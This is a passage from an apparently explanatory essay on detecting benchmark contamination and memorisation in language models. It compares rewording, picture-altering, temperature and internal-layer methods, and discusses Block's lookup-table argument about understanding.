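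RepliQA's high fidelity means much less. Suppose a clean model gets 2% of the questions right in English and, independently, 2% right in Chinese. The results would still agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or 96%, of the questions, because the model is nearly always wrong. The measured fidelity of the translation was 0.962.

Low resistance can also have causes other than recall. Resistance falls with every changed result, including when a model gets a question wrong that it used to get right. Mild contamination with GSM8K made Vicuna 7B fail 22% of the original questions it had solved before. On that benchmark, resistance stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 however the researchers changed the questions. Some of the changed results probably come from the disturbance that any further training causes, which no update to the questions could prevent. Training a third copy of each model for as long on unrelated material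 would have shown how many. Sun and colleagues report no such copy, so their results on GSM8K may make the updates look worse than they are.

### Changing the picture and the answer

A study of models that take images as well as text had much more success at exposing contamination. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, kept each question and its answer options but altered the picture so that a different option became correct. In one example, a model has to read the speed limit from a road sign, which shows 35 in the original picture and 45 in the altered one.

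To make a variant, the researchers picked a new answer at random. GPT-4o then described a version of the scene in which that answer would be right, and an image generator drew it, following the outlines of the original image. People discarded any picture that left the answer unclear. This left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes, and 495 of the 1,500 in MMStar, a broader one.

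Park and colleagues contaminated two models by training them on the benchmarks for one to three passes. They used both standard training and LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters. The table shows scores on MMStar after three passes.

| Model | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA 7B, contaminated (LoRA) | 54.3% | 38.2% |
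| LLaVA 7B, contaminated (standard) | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, contaminated (LoRA) | 96.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, contaminated (standard) | 99.0% | 56.0% |

The altered pictures were easier, partly because the generator tended to make the important detail larger and clearer. Clean models therefore improved, while every contaminated model got worse. Contaminated models also did far worse than clean ones on the altered pictures, so what they had memorised was leading to wrong answers.

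The method still worked when the models had trained on paraphrased questions, though the signal was sometimes weaker. After three passes of standard training on paraphrases of MMStar, LLaVA scored 62.4% on the original pictures and 58.0% on the altered ones. With LoRA, it scored 62.2% and 40.8%. Paraphrasing had changed the words but not the pictures or the answers, so the model could still link a familiar picture to a stored answer.

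Park and colleagues treat any fall in score as a sign of contamination. That rule depends on the variants being easier, so that a clean model has room to improve. They also tested models on pairs of real photographs that show similar scenes but have different answers. The clean LLaVA scored 65.6% on one set and 65.9% on the other, a gap so small that chance alone could make a clean model look contaminated. The contaminated copies were still easy to identify, with scores falling from 98.6% to 53.1% in the worst case.

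The sign of contamination was weak when the researchers mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training examples and trained a model on them once. This model's score fell from 51.8% on the original questions to 50.0% on the altered ones, a difference of eight questions, while the clean model's rose from 52.1% to 56.4%. Contamination had not raised the score on the original questions, so the model may have memorised little.

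### Why the two studies disagree

Rewording a question differs from changing its picture mainly in whether the correct answer changes. A model that recognises a reworded question can still answer correctly from memory. Park and colleagues changed the picture so that the stored answer was wrong, and recognising the question then hurt performance.

Their own experiments include a direct comparison. Besides altering pictures, they rotated the answer options, which leaves the right answer the same, and counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option in every position. On this stricter test, the contaminated Qwen model with standard training scored 92.7%, against 56.0% for the clean model. Anyone who had tried only the rotation would have seen the contaminated model's score fall slightly from 99.0%, and might have concluded that it could really do the tasks. Altering the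 pictures lowered its score to 56.0%.

Rotation did expose the copy trained with LoRA, whose score fell from 96.0% to 55.8%. The model and the benchmark were the same in both cases, so whether recall survives a change can depend on how the model learned the answers.

Park and colleagues want to detect contamination, while Sun and colleagues want a repaired benchmark that gives the same results as an uncontaminated one. The altered pictures would do badly by Sun and colleagues' standard. The clean LLaVA's score rose by 31.5 points, so at least 31.5% of its results changed and fidelity can be at most 0.685. On the altered pictures, the clean model and the copy with standard training differ by 32.3 points, so resistance is at most 0.677. A variant that makes contaminated models fail is useful for detecting them, but their scores on it don't show how they would have done without the contamination.

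### When recall survives a rewording

Some contaminated models solve almost none of the problems once the wording changes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test problems and their solutions. Scores on the original problems jumped at around 100 copies, and some models scored close to 100%. The researchers then tested models trained on up to 316 copies on two altered sets, one with the problems reworded and one with the numbers changed. No model solved more than 0.04% of either set, or two problems in 5,000.

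These models had at most 344 million parameters and could do almost no mathematics without contamination. They had apparently learned strings of text, which were useless once the opening words changed. Sun and colleagues used models that were about ten to a hundred times larger and already capable. A capable model may be able to match differently worded questions that mean the same thing, which could help it find a stored answer. If so, rewording should disrupt recall less as models improve, although no experiment here tested the same method across the whole range of sizes.

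Schaeffer and colleagues also found a way to disrupt recall without changing the task. They raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Errors accumulate over a long recitation. A model with a 99% chance of keeping to the memorised text at each token would reproduce 100 tokens 37% of the time and 400 tokens only 2% of the time. A model that can do mathematics might recover from an unusual word by continuing the solution in another way, so the test may work less well on capable models that have also memorised the answers.

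Recall also depends on when in training a model sees the benchmark questions. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair were trained on the same web text, but one was also trained on planted passages, including benchmark questions that appeared between 1 and 256 times. Memorisation is defined by this comparison between a model that has seen a text and one that has not. When the planted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten it by the end. Sun and colleagues contaminated their models in the last stage of training, which probably made recall as strong as it could be.

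Wei and colleagues found that on three benchmarks, planting a single copy of a question raised accuracy on that question. With small exceptions, it did not help with other questions from the same benchmark, so the models had learned answers and not how to do the task. Contamination even did harm on WinoGrande, which asks which of two things fits a gap. Its questions come in pairs that differ slightly but have opposite answers. For example, one question might ask what is too big when a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase, and its partner what is too small. Models that had seen one question of a pair did worse on its partner than on new questions, the same reversal that the altered pictures caused.

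Experiments with paraphrased training data have produced conflicting results. One of the Hubble models was trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions and then failed the originals. But *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on paraphrased MMLU questions raised Llama 2's score from about 50% to nearly 89%. The amount of exposure may explain the difference. Planted text of all kinds made up only 0.08% of the smaller Hubble training set, whereas brief training on little except the benchmark could produce much stronger memorisation.

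### A table that passes every test

Answer-changing variants catch a model that has stored only the original answers, but they would not catch one that had also stored the answer to every variant. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass as intelligent, but it only looks up replies, and Block argued that any intelligence it displays belongs to the people who wrote them. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

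A lookup table could cover a benchmark much more easily than conversation, because a benchmark has far fewer possible inputs. The 35,000 symbolic mathematics problems in ASyMOB would fit in a very small table. A word problem with three two-digit numbers has 90³, or 729,000, variants, which is also manageable.

The table soon becomes too large to store, though. A problem with six three-digit numbers has 900⁶ variants, or about 5 × 10¹⁷. Storing a single bit for each answer would take about 33,000 times the capacity of a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. A model that reliably solves random samples of such problems must be calculating the answers in some way.

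The sample also has to be large enough. A model that has stored the answers to 90% of the variants and fails the rest would pass 20 random variants in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), but 50 in a row only 0.5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if a model passes n random variants without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so 100 passes would put it below 3%.

A stable score can rule out a table of memorised answers only if the variants have different answers. A model could pass a million rewordings of one question by recognising the question and recalling a single stored answer, so stability under rewording is weak evidence of understanding. A stable score across a vast number of numerical variants does rule out a table, but the variants may all need the same short formula, and a model with only that formula would pass them all.

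Developers could also train on the output of a variant generator, especially if its code is public. The model would then see so many examples that learning the rule behind them would be easier than memorising the answers. After training on thousands of problems about cars driving towards each other, it might divide the distance by the combined speed every time. It would solve new variants from the same generator but could still fail when the cars drive apart.

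Testing a model with new numbers is therefore less informative than testing it with new kinds of change. An experimenter could keep some templates private, write others after the model's training data were collected, and include changes that the generator never makes. Training on the generator would not easily explain a stable score across all of these. The best evidence would come from changes that require a different method, because such changes have no obvious limit and nobody can list them all in advance.

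### Is a learned procedure memorised or understood?

Most people learn long division from worked examples. They may remember the steps for life, but they haven't memorised the answer to a division they have never seen. The comparison that defines memorisation leads to the same conclusion about a model. If training on a thousand sums helps the model as much with new sums as with those thousand, it has learned a skill rather than memorised the tasks.

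That may still not be understanding. Somebody can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 correctly for years without knowing why it works. Another person knows that the numbers from 1 to 100 form 50 pairs that each add up to 101 (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on). Asked for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 60, the second person can adapt the idea and make 15 pairs that each add up to 60, which gives 900. The first person may have to stop or use the formula anyway, as the imaginary model Ben did.

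Both people give the same answers to ordinary sums, so a benchmark of ordinary sums can't distinguish them. They differ in how far a problem can change before their method fails, and in whether they notice when it does, so on this view understanding is a matter of degree. *MATH-Perturb* tests for these differences when it changes a problem so that the original method fails.

Someone who agrees with Block could object that a model might store a long list of procedures, with a rule for when to use each. Such a model might keep its score through many kinds of change and still, on Block's view, lack understanding if no general grasp of the subject connects the procedures. But the more unforeseen changes a model can handle, the less a fixed list can explain its success, for the same reason that a table of answers fails when there are too many variants. People who use benchmarks to predict how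 a model will do at work can leave the philosophical question open, because a procedure that works on the tasks they care about, and a warning when it doesn't apply, would be enough for them.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Another way to judge understanding is to read the model's reasoning. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked nine models to predict the output of 479 Python programs from LiveCodeBench and to explain their predictions. Experts examined every response with a correct prediction, without knowing which model had written it. They called the reasoning sound only if it correctly described how the program got from the input to the output.

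| Model | Correct predictions | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

One program checks whether a word consists of the initials of a list of words. Given the list "an", "apple" and the word "a", it returns False, because the initials are "aa". Mistral correctly predicted False, but wrongly explained that "apple" does not begin with "a". It is easy to guess correctly when a program has only two possible outputs. Most of the models also had up to five attempts and were told after each wrong answer that it was wrong, so they were almost certain to get a true-or-false question right by the second attempt.

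The experts may have accepted some flawed reasoning as sound, so the true shares of flawed reasoning could be higher than those in the table. In one problem, Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. On its second attempt it listed 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8, leaving out 3, but still gave the correct total of seven. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this as an example of sound reasoning.

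For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the reported share is about one program each. Lucky answers seem to mainly affect small, older models, at least on short programs. LiveCodeBench dates from 2024 and these two models from late 2025, so they may have trained on it. A sound explanation doesn't rule that out, because a model that has memorised the answer may also be able to explain the steps correctly.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also report that rewriting the programs lowered scores by up to 70 points, but they don't report how many programs each change applied to, so the largest falls are not safe evidence of anything about the models. Those falls came from loop unrolling, which moves the last one or two rounds of a loop to after the loop. Gemini 3 dropped from 100% to 29.6%, GPT-5.2 from 97.1% to 29.0%, and Mistral from 32.6% to 10.4%. All nine models, whether weak or nearly perfect, kept between 24%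 and 33% of their original score. The results would look like this even if unrolling did no harm, provided that only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be unrolled and the rest counted as failures.

Since answers and explanations can both mislead, some researchers look inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and He and colleagues recorded which first digit of the answer ranked highest at each layer. On problems a model seemed to have memorised, the top digit tended to stop changing at an earlier layer. They trained a small program to recognise this pattern. When they reworded the problems, the program flagged 56% to 93% of the memorised ones, depending on the model, and 2% to 13% of the others.

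Most of the memorised problems came from older competitions and the others from newer sources, so early commitment might partly reflect how easy a problem is. He and colleagues therefore also trained a model repeatedly on a chosen set of problems and ran the detector before and after. The share of problems flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%, while the share whose exact text the model could complete rose from 17.8% to 78.5%, so the detector missed many problems that the model had memorised.
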